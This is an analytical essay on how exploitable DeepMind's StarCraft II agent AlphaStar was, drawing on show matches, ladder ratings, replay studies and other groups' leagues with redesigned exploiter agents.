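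Players faced a different agent in each game, chosen from the Nash distribution of the January league. David Silver, who co-led the project, described this distribution to viewers as "the least exploitable set of five agents", according to Synced. Changing agents made exploits harder to use, because a player who found a weakness in one agent could use it again only if the next agent shared it.

### How speed affects the reading of the ten wins

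In StarCraft II, a player who moves units faster and more precisely can beat a larger army, so an opponent may find a real flaw in that player's strategy and still lose the battle that follows. The dispute over whether the December matches were fair therefore matters for judging how much they reveal about the agents' weaknesses.

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, whose rapid-fire keys inflated his figure. These averages don't separate combat from other actions. Korzekwa measured peaks over five-second intervals in the MaNa games and in 15 replays of matches between professionals. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, partly by holding down a key or flicking between groups of units, but their peaks during fights were mostly 200 to 350. He found no human player who clearly exceeded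 450 in combat. AlphaStar averaged over 500 for more than five seconds on six occasions, and in every game against MaNa it had a burst of nearly 500 or more. The gap is wide, although Korzekwa had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat.

AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, except for areas hidden from its units, while a person sees one screen at a time and has to move the camera.

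DeepMind concluded in January that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, rather than through faster clicks, quicker reactions or its view of the map. Five days later, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's rate of effective actions in bursts was sometimes higher than both players'. Korzekwa thinks speed probably decided the matches, but considers this hard to prove. If he is right, the ten wins are weak evidence that the agents' strategies had few weaknesses.

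### MaNa's win in January 2019

After the December matches, DeepMind trained a prototype that had to move a camera as a human player does. It trained for seven days against the January league, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. On DeepMind's internal leaderboard it passed 7,000 MMR, well above the estimated ratings of TLO and MaNa. MaNa played it live during the broadcast on 24 January.

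A columnist for the games magazine The Escapist describes how he won:

1. AlphaStar took an early lead through faster and more accurate control. It built a large army, mostly of one type of unit, and marched towards MaNa's base.
2. MaNa flew a couple of units into the middle of AlphaStar's base. They could do some damage there, but they were no serious threat.
3. AlphaStar turned its whole army round and marched it home.
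4. As soon as the army arrived, MaNa flew his units away.
5. The army set out across the map again, and MaNa came back with the same units.
6. AlphaStar repeated the mistake until MaNa had built an army big enough to win.

Each round trip gave MaNa time to build, and he lost almost nothing by it. The columnist writes that a person might have left a few units at home, built defensive towers or one or two flying units, or ignored the raid and destroyed MaNa's base.

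Accounts differ on how much the raids mattered. The pseudonymous writer gwern, commenting online about the live game, noticed that during MaNa's final attack a group of AlphaStar's units seemed to walk past without fighting. In the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a poster relays MaNa's opinion that dropping Immortals (heavily armoured ground units) into the base did not win him the game. This is second-hand, but it is a reason not to credit the raids with the whole result.

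Even a strong favourite often loses a single game, so the result barely affects the prototype's rating. The repeated mistake is more informative, because AlphaStar met the same simple situation several times within a few minutes and kept giving the same bad response.

Korzekwa considers three explanations:

- **The camera.** The agent may not have coped with having to remember parts of the map it could no longer see. It seemed unwilling to split its army, which fits this explanation.
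- **Too little training.** The prototype had trained for about as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa.
- **An old flaw.** The December agents may have had the same weakness, and MaNa found it only in his sixth game.

He favours the first two but doesn't rule out the third, because nobody outside DeepMind knows whether any agent in the league had used such raids. If MaNa had tried the same raid against the December agents, the result would have helped distinguish the third explanation from the others.

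*Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) counts the professionals' record as one win in eleven games, but the eleventh game was against a different kind of agent, with less training and a narrower view. None of the eleven agents came from the league that DeepMind later described in *Nature*, with its permanent main exploiters and league exploiters. MaNa's win shows that an agent could reach a very high internal rating and still lose to a simple trick, but not whether the later exploiters would have removed that weakness.

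### The Battle.net test

DeepMind tested the agents from the later league on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, in the summer of 2019. According to Blizzard's notice to players, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, European players could opt in, and the normal matchmaking rules then decided whether they met AlphaStar. They would not know which of their games were against it, because DeepMind wanted to see how it did when people used "their usual mix of strategies". AlphaStar did not learn from the games.

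Vinyals and colleagues tested the agents for all three races at three stages of training:

| Stage | Days in the league | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0 | 30 | 3,699 MMR on average, above 84% of players |
| Midpoint | 27 | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 | 30 | 5,835 to 6,275 MMR, above 99.8% of players |

The comparison group was the roughly 90,000 people who had played enough on the European server to hold a rank. Most players opted in to matches against the agents. The agents played on only four maps, because Blizzard had changed the set of seven a few weeks earlier and DeepMind chose not to retrain the agents. People can avoid some maps too, but must accept at least four.

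DeepMind had also tightened the limits on speed and view. An agent could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and each camera move counted as one. The Nature paper compares the final agents with human players by effective actions per minute, which leave out needless repetition. The agents averaged 183 to 211, depending on race, and the people 165 to 205. At the 99.9th percentile, the agents reached 487 to 655 and the people 671 to 1,259. Korzekwa's point about combat applies to these peaks too, but in the ladder replays he examined, which players believed were AlphaStar's, the peaks were no higher than 380 APM and occurred outside combat.

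TLO wrote that AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman. He advised DeepMind on the limits and is an author of the paper, so his opinion is well informed but not independent. AlphaStar kept some unusual abilities, such as selecting units anywhere on the map, but Vinyals and colleagues say it did not seem to exploit them. Speed is therefore a much less likely explanation for the ladder results than for the December wins.

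### How players identified AlphaStar

DeepMind stopped the midpoint test early because players had worked out which accounts belonged to AlphaStar. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, some players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. When they watched the replays, they saw actions that would be very hard or impossible for a person.

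Lowko, a Dutch player who streams his games, became suspicious when a beaten opponent behaved oddly near the end of a match. According to Korzekwa, the replay showed that the opponent never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that strong players use to select sets of units. Korzekwa found no clear case of a player recognising AlphaStar during a game.

Vinyals and colleagues say that the agents lost their anonymity after 50 games and that the team stopped the test while the ratings were still rising. The midpoint ratings are therefore probably too low, and the early stop may account for some of the apparent progress between day 27 and day 44.

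For the final test, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched between them regularly. This kept the conditions steady, but it also prevented players from recognizing AlphaStar and working together to beat it, which could have exposed an unusual weakness.

### How DeepMind computed the final ratings

Battle.net normally updates a rating after each game. With several accounts per agent, that would have produced several separate ratings, so Vinyals and colleagues went back to the probability model that Blizzard uses. If an agent has rating $r$ and its opponent has rating $r_i$, the agent's chance of winning is

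$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - r_i}{400\sqrt{2 + u^2 + u_i^2}}\right) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $u$ and $u_i$ measure how uncertain the two ratings are. DeepMind set both to 0.1, the lowest value that Battle.net allows, which gives the 568. An advantage of 200 points means a 64% chance of winning, and an advantage of 568 means 84%.

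They then chose the value of $r$ that made the agent's actual wins and losses most likely. As a check, they applied the method to TLO's latest 200 matches and got 6,334, compared with Battle.net's average of 6,336 for him.

The next table gives the results by race. The last column is the opponents' rating, found by solving the formula for it as if all 30 had the same rating.

| Agent | Rating | Wins against all | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg | Implied opponent |
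|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 | about 5,730 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 | about 5,900 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 | about 5,690 |

The Terran and Zerg agents won the same number of games, so the 213-point difference in their ratings comes entirely from the strength of their opponents.

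Each rating comes from only thirty games, so its 95% interval extends roughly 250 to 300 points in both directions. The Zerg agent's true rating could plausibly have been 5,580, which would still have put it above about 99.5% of players. The results against single races are too noisy to interpret because they come from even fewer games. The Zerg agent was rated 6,500 against Zerg after six games and 5,531 against Terran after ten.

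Judging by the ladder ratings, the December matches also seem a poor guide to how strong the later agents were. By Blizzard's formula, the final Protoss agent would win about 46% of its games against a player with TLO's rating of 6,334, and the final Zerg agent would win about 19%.

### What the ladder could detect

An agent with a weakness that many ladder players could exploit would lose to weak opponents more often than its rating predicts. Vinyals and colleagues compared win rates at different rating gaps and found that AlphaStar's closely followed Blizzard's curve, as did those of human players above 6,000 MMR. This is a rough check because it covers only 90 games, but it is reasonable evidence that no common ladder strategy reliably beat the final agents.

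Games against people can easily miss a rare exploit. If the agent normally wins 60% of its games and one opponent in 50 uses a plan that beats it every time, there is a 55% chance that nobody uses the plan in 30 games. Even over a very long test, the plan would lower the agent's rating by fewer than 20 points, although the agent would be maximally exploitable.

Vinyals and colleagues chose blind conditions to estimate AlphaStar's strength while the opposition stayed roughly the same, and they state that the test does not directly measure "susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The rating method also depends on stable opposition, because it treats the games as independent draws from one distribution. That assumption fails when people study an opponent and return with a better plan.

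In a test of exploitability, unlike in the ladder test, strong players would know that they were facing AlphaStar and could play one frozen agent as often as they liked. If somebody learned to win 90% of the games, the agent's exploitability would be at least 0.8. MaNa would have been a good candidate, since he told DeepMind in October 2019 that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

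On the ladder, the final agents' ratings averaged about 2,350 points higher than the supervised agents', but that gain came from league training as a whole. DeepMind did not enter an agent from a league without exploiters, so the ratings don't show how much of the gain came from the exploiters.

### BlizzCon 2019

In early November 2019, a few days after the *Nature* paper appeared, AlphaStar reportedly beat Serral, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention. The evidence is poor. It comes from a forum thread, franzji (2019), in which one user linked to two tweets by TLO and summarised them as a 4–1 win in Zerg against Zerg. Another user added that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys. A third wrote that Serral was playing as or against Protoss, which contradicts the first user's summary.

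Professionals practise with one set of keys for years, so unfamiliar equipment is a serious handicap in a game that requires hundreds of actions a minute. The ladder ratings suggest that the result was unusual. If Serral were only as strong as TLO, who was rated 6,334, a Zerg agent rated 5,835 would win at least four games out of five about once in 180 attempts. Even at the top of its margin of error, near 6,080, the agent would do so about 4% of the time. The equipment may have severely handicapped Serral, the agent may have been stronger than the one on the ladder, or the users may have misreported the result.

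It is unclear from the thread which version of AlphaStar played, what limits it had, or whether Serral faced the same agent in all five games. If he did, the games were at least a short series of repeated play against one agent. How he won his single game could have been more informative than the score, but the thread doesn't describe it.

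## Weaknesses players and analysts found in AlphaStar's play

DeepMind released replays of 90 games by the supervised agents, 180 from the midpoint test and 90 by the final agents. Unlike a ladder rating, the replays show how an agent lost, because they record every action by both players. But outsiders can't test whether an attack that beat an agent would work again, because DeepMind did not publish the trained networks.

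### How Liu read the replays

In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu (2021), who had already built a small-scale reproduction of AlphaStar, reviewed all 90 games played by the final agents. For each game, the tables list the result, the opponent's league, AlphaStar's opening, whether AlphaStar scouted and how fast both players acted. Liu also describes most games in a sentence or two and comments on many.

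Liu covered every game, so the tables are not biased towards striking ones, but the examples in the main text are. One person judged all the replays, without defining what counted as scouting or as an opening. The comments also contain mistakes. For example, one on a Terran game says AlphaStar's army had Disruptors, which only Protoss can build, and the same comment appears in the Protoss table.

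The basic counts hold up well. Liu lists 61 wins and 29 losses, which matches the total that Scientific American gives.

| Opponent's league | Games | AlphaStar's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 42 | 23 |
| Master (the league below) | 45 | 38 |
| Unranked | 3 | 0 |

The win rates against Grandmasters were 79% for the Protoss agent, 33% for Terran and 54% for Zerg, an average of 55.25%. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, someone who watched the Grandmaster games independently reports the same average. Liu thinks two of the three unranked opponents played at Grandmaster level. One of the 61 wins came against a player who quit a second after the game started.

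Liu mainly criticises AlphaStar for scouting too little, repeating the same openings, rarely changing its plan and being easy to beat with novel tactics. *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, the successor to Liu's paper, lists much the same limitations: a lack of strategic view, reasoning, scouting, planning and changes in tactics. It also analyses AlphaStar's replays, so it isn't independent confirmation.

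### Scouting and repeated openings

In Liu's tables, the Protoss agent sent out a scout in 15 of its 30 games, always against Terran or Zerg. The Zerg agent never scouted with a worker and relied on Overlords, flying units that are much slower. The Terran agent sent a worker in only five games, all against other Terrans, to look for enemy barracks hidden near its base. The opponent used a barracks rush in all five. Either the agent had noticed some sign of the rush, or Liu recorded scouting only when it mattered.

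AlphaStar did some scouting. One LessWrong commenter first wrote that it watched enemy units but ignored enemy buildings. The commenter withdrew the claim after Vinyals and TLO went on the Pylon Show, a StarCraft talk show, and showed an agent checking for a Lair, the building that gives Zerg access to more advanced units. According to the commenter, Vinyals and TLO also accepted that AlphaStar scouted less well than it did other things, and that this limited some of its strategies.

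AlphaStar could also fail to respond to what it saw. In one game as Protoss, its worker saw that the Zerg opponent had not built a second base, and the agent saw three enemy workers leaving home, both signs of an early attack. The agent carried on as usual and lost to workers that turned into Spine Crawlers (Zerg defensive towers) at its base.

The agents' openings varied very little. The Zerg agent built a quick second base and attacked with Ravagers, an artillery unit, in 28 of its 30 games. The Protoss agent raided the enemy's workers with Adepts, a light ground unit, and then with Oracles in 27 of its 30. Liu attributes this to PFSP, which trains an agent to be the best response to a mixture of opponents, and that response need not vary from game to game.

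Repetition is not necessarily a weakness. A main exploiter would have faced a main agent's favourite opening many times, so the openings are probably among the best-tested parts of AlphaStar's play. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player quoted by DeepMind, thought AlphaStar's strategies were "entirely its own", but an agent can play in a way that no human does and still play that way every time.

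### Rushes

About half of AlphaStar's losses involved an early attack with buildings. Liu describes 18 opponents who placed cannons, bunkers or Spine Crawlers in or near AlphaStar's territory, or used hidden barracks to get soldiers there sooner. AlphaStar won four of these games.

| Agent | Games with such a rush | Won | Other games | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 4 | 1 | 26 | 24 |
| Terran | 6 | 2 | 24 | 16 |
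| Zerg | 8 | 1 | 22 | 17 |
| All | 18 | 4 (22%) | 72 | 57 (79%) |

The gap is too large to be due to chance alone, but the table probably exaggerates it. Liu's short descriptions are more likely to mention a rush that decided the game than one that failed after a minute. The category also comes from grouping the games after reading them. Adding two borderline Terran losses, in which the opponent built near AlphaStar's base but won with other units, would make the record slightly worse.

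AlphaStar's ladder results don't rule out a weakness to particular strategies. Its win rate at each rating gap followed Blizzard's curve, which suggested that no common strategy reliably beat it, but the curve averages over strategies. An agent that does badly against rushes and unusually well against everything else can still fit that curve.

One cannon rush, in a Protoss mirror match against a Grandmaster, went like this:

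1. The opponent placed two Pylons in a narrow space near AlphaStar's base. Pylons supply the power that cannons need.
2. The opponent started a cannon between the Pylons.
3. AlphaStar sent workers to attack, which is a sensible response. But it divided them between the Pylons and the unfinished cannon, and the cannon survived.
4. AlphaStar slowed the attack with an Immortal and two shield batteries, which are buildings that restore nearby units' shields.
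5. Two enemy Oracles then killed its workers, and it lost.

Liu thinks the agent had learned to stop the usual cannon rush but had not learned the key to defending against cannon rushes, so a small change in the opponent's placement was enough to beat it. In another game, the opponent blocked the way with three Pylons, built a cannon behind them and wiped out AlphaStar's workers. The Protoss agent beat a third cannon rusher, who executed the rush badly.

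The Zerg agent seems to have been the most vulnerable. When one opponent cannon-rushed its second base, its workers wandered around and many died. Liu suggests that it had trained less against cannon rushes than the other agents had, but this is a guess from the replays, since DeepMind has published no records of that training.

### Invisible attackers

The Protoss agent lost only one game to a Master player. The opponent, playing Zerg, opened with a surprise attack through a Nydus Worm, a tunnel that lets units emerge inside an enemy base. They then defended with Lurkers, which attack from underground and are invisible unless the enemy has a detector nearby.

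For several minutes, AlphaStar repeatedly attacked, took losses from enemies it couldn't see, and retreated. It could have built an Observer, a flying detector, at any time, but did not.

Liu asks whether the agent had ever learned that it needs a detector against invisible units, and argues that such systems learn by induction and can't deduce a counter from the rules. According to notes on the same game, AlphaStar had a detector, an Observer, but the opponent killed it and AlphaStar didn't replace it. The agent may have known to build Observers in the situations where they usually appear without connecting them to the invisible units it was facing. A human player at this level would normally have replaced the Observer after the first failed attack.

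### The transport trick, again

MaNa beat the AlphaStar prototype in January 2019 partly by flying a few units into its base and withdrawing them whenever its army came home. The final agents trained in a league with dedicated exploiters, but Liu found opponents using a similar trick in two of the final Zerg agent's losses.

In the first game, a Grandmaster kept much of AlphaStar's army occupied for a long time with two Archons, which are powerful Protoss fighters, and a Warp Prism, a flying transport. Liu compares this directly with MaNa's strategy. The Grandmaster recovered from a poor start and won the last battle. In the second game, a Master player disrupted the agent's second base with cannons, then lured its army around with a Warp Prism and two Immortals.

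Both opponents also had other advantages, so the transport may not have decided either game. The games are still useful evidence because the same bad response appeared in a prototype trained for seven days and in an agent trained for 44 days in a league built to expose flaws. This fits Korzekwa's suggestion that the weakness was an old one, although the January league was separate and the prototype was a Protoss agent.

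### Other plans that confused the agents

Liu describes several other games in which AlphaStar kept doing something that could not work:

- **Battlecruisers.** The Zerg agent was close to winning when its Terran opponent began to raid it with Battlecruisers, large warships that can teleport across the map. They killed workers and Overlords, and AlphaStar never found an answer. By the end it was sending unarmed Overlords towards the ships.
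- **Building on creep.** Zerg structures spread a living carpet called creep, on which Terran can't build. A Zerg opponent spread creep over the place where the Terran agent wanted a new base. The game rejected its orders, and it kept trying to build there for several minutes.
- **Walls.** A Terran opponent closed the entrance to the base with Supply Depots. The Zerg agent's troops ran back and forth outside, and it never used its lead to attack. Liu suspects that it did not know what lay behind the wall, because it hadn't sent an Overlord over it. The Terran agent's fast Hellion vehicles did something similar outside a Protoss base.
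- **Trading bases.** The Zerg agent and a Terran opponent attacked each other's bases at the same time. AlphaStar had the larger army, but the opponent destroyed buildings faster and protected the remaining ones. AlphaStar's units wandered the map, and it didn't put up a building somewhere safe to stay alive.

Of AlphaStar's seven losses to Master players, four were to building rushes, and the other three involved the failures described above with Lurkers, a base on creep and a base trade. Against Grandmasters, AlphaStar also lost ordinary games in which the opponent fought better. This suggests that weaker players could beat AlphaStar mostly through plans it handled badly, but the evidence is not firm, because there were only seven losses and the one reader was looking for defects.

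AlphaStar's precise control may have hidden strategic mistakes, because an agent that wins most even battles can survive errors that would lose the game for a person. Liu estimates that the Protoss agent issued about 124 effective actions per minute besides camera movements, compared with 78 for its opponents, because it needed fewer actions to move its view. The estimate is rough because it combines two different counts.

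### What players and spectators saw

MaNa, an expert player, told DeepMind that he could still spot some of the weaknesses, but he did not name them. Other comments are more specific.

A player recalled in the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2* that an opponent had built an army of only air units and AlphaStar "didn't really know how to respond". The player found this interesting because strong players tend to play standard styles, while weaker ones often play strangely. Liu may be describing the same game, so the two accounts aren't necessarily independent. Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, then the top player in the UK, had studied the Zerg agent's games but never played it. He told the BBC that it often made inefficient strategic decisions but executed its strategy very well. Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft AI, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable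 to strategies it hadn't seen before.

According to the LessWrong post, AlphaStar played Serral at BlizzCon with its Protoss agent in three games, Terran in one and Zerg in one, and lost the Terran game. The summary on a StarCraft forum, which had all five as Zerg against Zerg, was therefore probably wrong. This mix of agents makes the 4–1 result less surprising. If Serral were only as strong as TLO, the ladder ratings would give AlphaStar at least four wins about 6% of the time, compared with once in 180 attempts if it had used only the Zerg agent.

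According to this account, the Terran agent built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack and kept building them after Serral had moved on to stronger late-game units, losing army after army. The Protoss agent left gaps between its buildings that let Zerg units run in and kill workers, but its economy and unit control were good enough for it to win anyway.

A commenter under the post says a streamer at the same event, also playing without his own equipment, won seven of ten games against AlphaStar. The commenter thought the streamer had largely figured out how the agent played by the end and would win over 90% of another hundred games. If the report is accurate, this is the closest thing to a public test of how AlphaStar fares against someone who plays it repeatedly. But it is second-hand, and the 90% figure is the commenter's guess. An evenly matched player would also win at least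 seven of ten games about 17% of the time.

Spectators also tend to share the funniest games. The LessWrong post describes an agent that trapped its own units between its factories, destroyed one building to let them out and immediately began to rebuild it, even though Terran can lift such buildings into the air. Another commenter traced the replay to the midpoint agent, so it isn't evidence about the final one, but a different commenter suspected that the final agent would make similar mistakes.

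In the forum thread where franzji linked to the BlizzCon broadcast, BronzeKnee claims that AlphaStar will walk into the same trap "again... and again... and again", and that he would crush it with cheese. He had apparently only watched replays. Liu's games partly support the claim about traps, because the agents repeated mistakes within a game. They can't show whether a trap works in game after game, because ladder players didn't know when they were facing AlphaStar. The claim about cheese is a boast, but AlphaStar's record against rushes makes it less far-fetched.

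### Grandmasters lose games too

AlphaStar's 29 losses in 90 games don't prove that it was exploitable. Battle.net pairs players of similar strength, so a human Grandmaster at AlphaStar's rating also loses many games, some of them to cannon rushes. Even professionals sometimes forget to build a detector or let a small raid distract them.

This is right about each individual loss. It also weakens the rush table, which has no human control group. If humans rated around 6,000 MMR also lose three quarters of the games in which a strong opponent attempts such a rush, AlphaStar's record is ordinary. Someone could check this with human replays from the same months, but Liu does not make the comparison.

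The reply is less convincing for repeated mistakes. A Grandmaster who cannot build on creep will stop trying, and one who loses soldiers to Lurkers will get a detector. An opponent can rely on a mistake that the agent doesn't correct, which makes the agent easier to exploit. A human who loses to a trick can also ask what happened and prepare for the next game.

This evidence isn't enough to calculate AlphaStar's exploitability, because the ladder players weren't looking for the best response to it and most couldn't have known they were playing it. If the 18 rush games were a fair sample, the rushers' 78% win rate would mean an average payoff of about 0.56. A mixed group of uninformed opponents would then have done better against AlphaStar than a main exploiter had to do to join the league early. Liu's descriptions are biased, so these figures are upper estimates of how well the rushes did.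 An opponent who knew the agent and could practise against it might still do much better.

### Why the exploiters may have missed these flaws

DeepMind has not published an explanation for any of these losses. The league's rules are documented, but their links to the flaws are conjecture, and some conjectures fit the rules much better than others.

Every exploiter began as the supervised agent and was penalized for departing from human play. Liu argues that such uses of human data kept AlphaStar from finding new tactics. This is a good explanation for weaknesses that no human would think of attacking, but it doesn't explain the ladder losses well, because AlphaStar lost those games to humans. If anything, human data should have made it easier for exploiters to find cannon rushes.

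The exception may be plans that people rarely use. An agent that imitates people will often attempt a common rush, but a long series of fake raids with a transport may appear in too few replays for it to learn the tactic.

The main exploiters plausibly missed slow strategies because they trained only briefly between resets. To use Battlecruisers against a main agent, an exploiter has to survive the early game against an opponent rated more than 2,000 points above its starting level, build a fleet that takes many resources, and control it well. Early in training, most of its games would end long before it had any Battlecruisers.

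The LessWrong post makes a related argument about Serral's win, that the league's Zerg agents never worked out late-game strategies, so the Terran agent never had to learn to counter them. The ladder record offers little support for this, since the Terran agent won 10 of 15 games against Zerg and 8 of 15 against the other races. Main agents were also sometimes rewarded for building the units that appeared in human games, which would have included late-game units. The argument may still hold for the strongest late-game play, which few ladder opponents could manage.

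Time limits can't easily explain the rushes, which are short and need few skills.

The league's 70% rule favoured main exploiters that could beat all three races, but many of the exploits Liu describes depend on facing one particular race. A rush that punishes the Zerg agent for not scouting may fail against the Protoss agent, which scouts Zerg and Terran opponents. An exploiter that specialised in this rush would lose too many games against the other races, so training would push it towards plans that work fairly well against all three. It could still have entered the league at the step limit, but probably with a weaker version of the rush. This follows fairly directly from the rule, but no published experiment tests it.

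In the league Vinyals and colleagues describe, exploiters had the same network design as their targets, so the two could share blind spots. In a base trade, for example, the attacker must understand when to protect or hide buildings. If the design makes this hard to learn, exploiters would be as bad at base trades as the main agents, and neither would punish the other's mistakes.

This explanation works only when the attack requires the skill that the defender lacks. The transport trick is different because the attacker has to fly away in time, while the defender has to leave a few units at home. In Liu's replays, the Protoss agent skillfully uses Warp Prisms to rescue units in battle, so a network of this kind could evidently control them. Placing cannons in a cannon rush and fighting them off are also separate skills.

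The best explanation for AlphaStar's weakness to cannon rushes seems to be that exploiters found it but used it badly. The main agents had almost certainly met cannon rushes in training, and Liu thinks they had learned a defence, but they may have learned to beat only the versions that exploiters could execute.

Suppose that early scouting lowers an agent's win rate by 2 percentage points in ordinary games but raises it from 20% to 60% against skilled human rushers. Scouting then improves the agent's overall win rate if such rushers are more than about 5% of its opponents. The exploiters' rushes are clumsier, and the agent beats them 90% of the time without scouting and 95% with it. Against these rushes, scouting improves the overall win rate only if they make up more than about 29% of the agent's games. PFSP gives few games to opponents that usually lose, so a main agent in the league would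 learn to skip scouting. On the ladder, where rushes appeared in at least a fifth of the games, skipping it would lower the agent's win rate considerably.

These numbers are invented, but the mechanism fits Liu's suggestion that AlphaStar scouted little because reinforcement learning favoured a stronger economy. It also fits the decline in the main exploiters' ratings, which Vinyals and colleagues read as a sign that the main agents were robust. AlphaStar's losses to rushes somewhat support Han and colleagues' view that the exploiters had become too weak to be useful, since people could still win with a kind of attack that exploiters could easily have learned.

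AlphaStar's main agents were given human strategies to follow in training but not on the ladder, where they settled into a few openings. If they were also given these strategies in training games against exploiters, the exploiters practised against a more varied opponent than human players faced. A counter to the agent's favourite opening would then have won the exploiters fewer games and might not have been worth learning. The published description does not make clear whether this happened.

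AlphaStar's networks did not change during the ladder test, so they could not learn between games. This explains why a flaw would persist after someone discovered it, but not why the exploiters missed it. *TStarBots* (2018) gives an example from an earlier StarCraft II program. One of its bots beat every built-in AI, but it lost consistently once a human player had worked out that it tended to rush with Zerglings, small and cheap Zerg fighters. The paper attributes this to the limited variety of the bot's training opponents and its shallow exploration.

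AlphaStar had far more varied opponents, and because its games were blind, people had little chance to look for weaknesses by playing it repeatedly. The replays show several attacks worth trying in repeated games against a frozen agent.

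## Other groups' StarCraft II leagues and redesigned exploiters

Anyone with a similar league could test these explanations by changing the exploiters, and three groups in China have built one. Han and colleagues at Tencent trained TStarBot-X in 2020. In the same year, the Beijing company inspir.ai trained StarCraft Commander, which Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) describe in *SCC*. Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, published ROA-Star in 2023. All three groups had far less computation than DeepMind, so they trained only one race, in mirror matches, on one map.

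| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | All three | Zerg | Terran | Protoss |
| Days of training | 44 | 57 | 58 | 50 |
| Steps per second, main agent | 50,000 | about 6,700 | about 800 | 11,000 |
| Total steps, main agent | 190 billion | about 35 billion | about 4 billion | 44 billion |
| Step limit of a main exploiter | 4 billion | 153 million | not given | 400 million |

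The totals are rough because the groups reused their data to different degrees. TStarBot-X, for example, learned from each step about five times. Even so, SCC's longest-trained main agent took about as many steps in 58 days as a single AlphaStar main exploiter could take between resets.

### Why a copy of AlphaStar's league disappointed

TStarBot-X ran on 144 GPUs. Han and colleagues calculated that their league consumed training data at about 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate and generated it at about 1/73. Both gaps are about twice as large if AlphaStar's published speed counts each step only once, which the dates of its saved players suggest.

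They began with a small copy of AlphaStar's league, which had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but in several repetitions it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, either a Zergling rush or a push with Roaches, a sturdy ground unit. The whole league built only a few kinds of unit.

Han and colleagues blame this mostly on the exploiters' training time. If they had kept AlphaStar's step limits, one training period would have taken more than ten days, so each exploiter could have finished at most five in the whole run. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as training went on. Their supervised agent was also weaker than AlphaStar's and sometimes lost to players in Platinum, two leagues below Master, so each reset set an exploiter back further.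 Zerg mirror matches added to the problem because they offered fewer new strategies to find.

The failure of the copy shows that AlphaStar's exploiters need a lot of computation. It doesn't show that they failed at DeepMind's scale.

### Exploiters that inherit from earlier exploiters

Han and colleagues first changed the agents that exploiters start from. They trained six extra versions of the supervised agent, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as Lurkers, Nydus Worms or a worker attack. A *specific exploiter* works like a main exploiter but resets to one of these agents, so it doesn't have to discover the strategy by chance.

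Han and colleagues then designed an *evolutionary exploiter*, which at a reset continues from the past evolutionary exploiter with the best win rate against the main agent. In trials, this could add several strong exploiters with similar strategies to the league in quick succession, which disrupted the main agent's training. They left this type out of their 57-day run.

The run relied instead on *adaptive evolutionary exploiters*. At each reset, such an exploiter looks for past models that no later model has continued and that win between 20% and 50% of their games against the current main agent. It continues from the one closest to 50%. If there are none, it goes back to its supervised starting network. One of the paper's examples runs like this:

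1. Model 1 starts from the supervised network. By the end of its training period its win rate is between 20% and 50%, so model 2 continues from it.
2. Model 2 ends above 50%. No other model qualifies, so model 3 starts again from the supervised network.
3. The main agent keeps learning, and model 2's win rate drops to 48%. Model 3 has reached 40%.
4. Model 4 continues from model 2, because 48% is closer to 50%.

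The upper limit stops the league from filling up with near-copies of one strong exploit. A model that wins more than half its games stays in the league for the main agent to practise against, while the next exploiter tries a different strategy.

The final league had one main agent on 32 GPUs and eight adaptive exploiters on 8 GPUs each. One exploiter attacked only the main agent, one attacked the whole league, and six started from the specialists. They played about 25.7 million matches in 57 days and produced 583 saved agents, made up of 124 main agents, 452 exploiters and 7 supervised agents. On the last day, the main agent won more than half its games against each of them except a few of the most recent exploiters.

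These exploiters have a better record than AlphaStar's main exploiters, whose ratings fell over time, but the inheritance rule partly guarantees this. A new exploiter that starts from a model with a 45% win rate is competitive before it begins training, and it can stay competitive through good all-round play without finding a new flaw. The recent exploiters that beat the main agent are more convincing, because a win rate above 50% puts a lower bound on the main agent's exploitability. However, Han and colleagues don't report how far above 50% they got.

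### Hand-written rules and the seven-day comparisons

Han and colleagues also wrote six rules by hand and penalised the main agent for ignoring them, which makes it harder to tell what the exploiters contributed. One rule is to produce an Overseer, a flying detector, after seeing enemy Lurkers. AlphaStar's Protoss agent lost a ladder game because it had no detector against Lurkers. In TStarBot-X's league, the main agent builds more Overseers against an exploiter that uses Lurkers, but it may have learned to do so from the rule.

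The other change came on day 43, when they began to penalise each agent during the first four minutes of a game for departing from its own copy saved about 12 hours earlier. AlphaStar's comparable penalty always uses the supervised agent as the reference, but in this league that agent was too weak to be a good one. All the agents improved sharply afterwards.

Han and colleagues tested the changes in seven-day runs on all 144 GPUs, so every run used the same amount of computation. This may not have been true of DeepMind's ablations.

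| League | Result against the copy of AlphaStar's league |
|---|---|
| New exploiters | Main agents clearly stronger, league as a whole only slightly stronger |
| New exploiters and hand-written rules | A slight further gain |
| New exploiters, rules and the penalty for sudden change | A large further gain for both |

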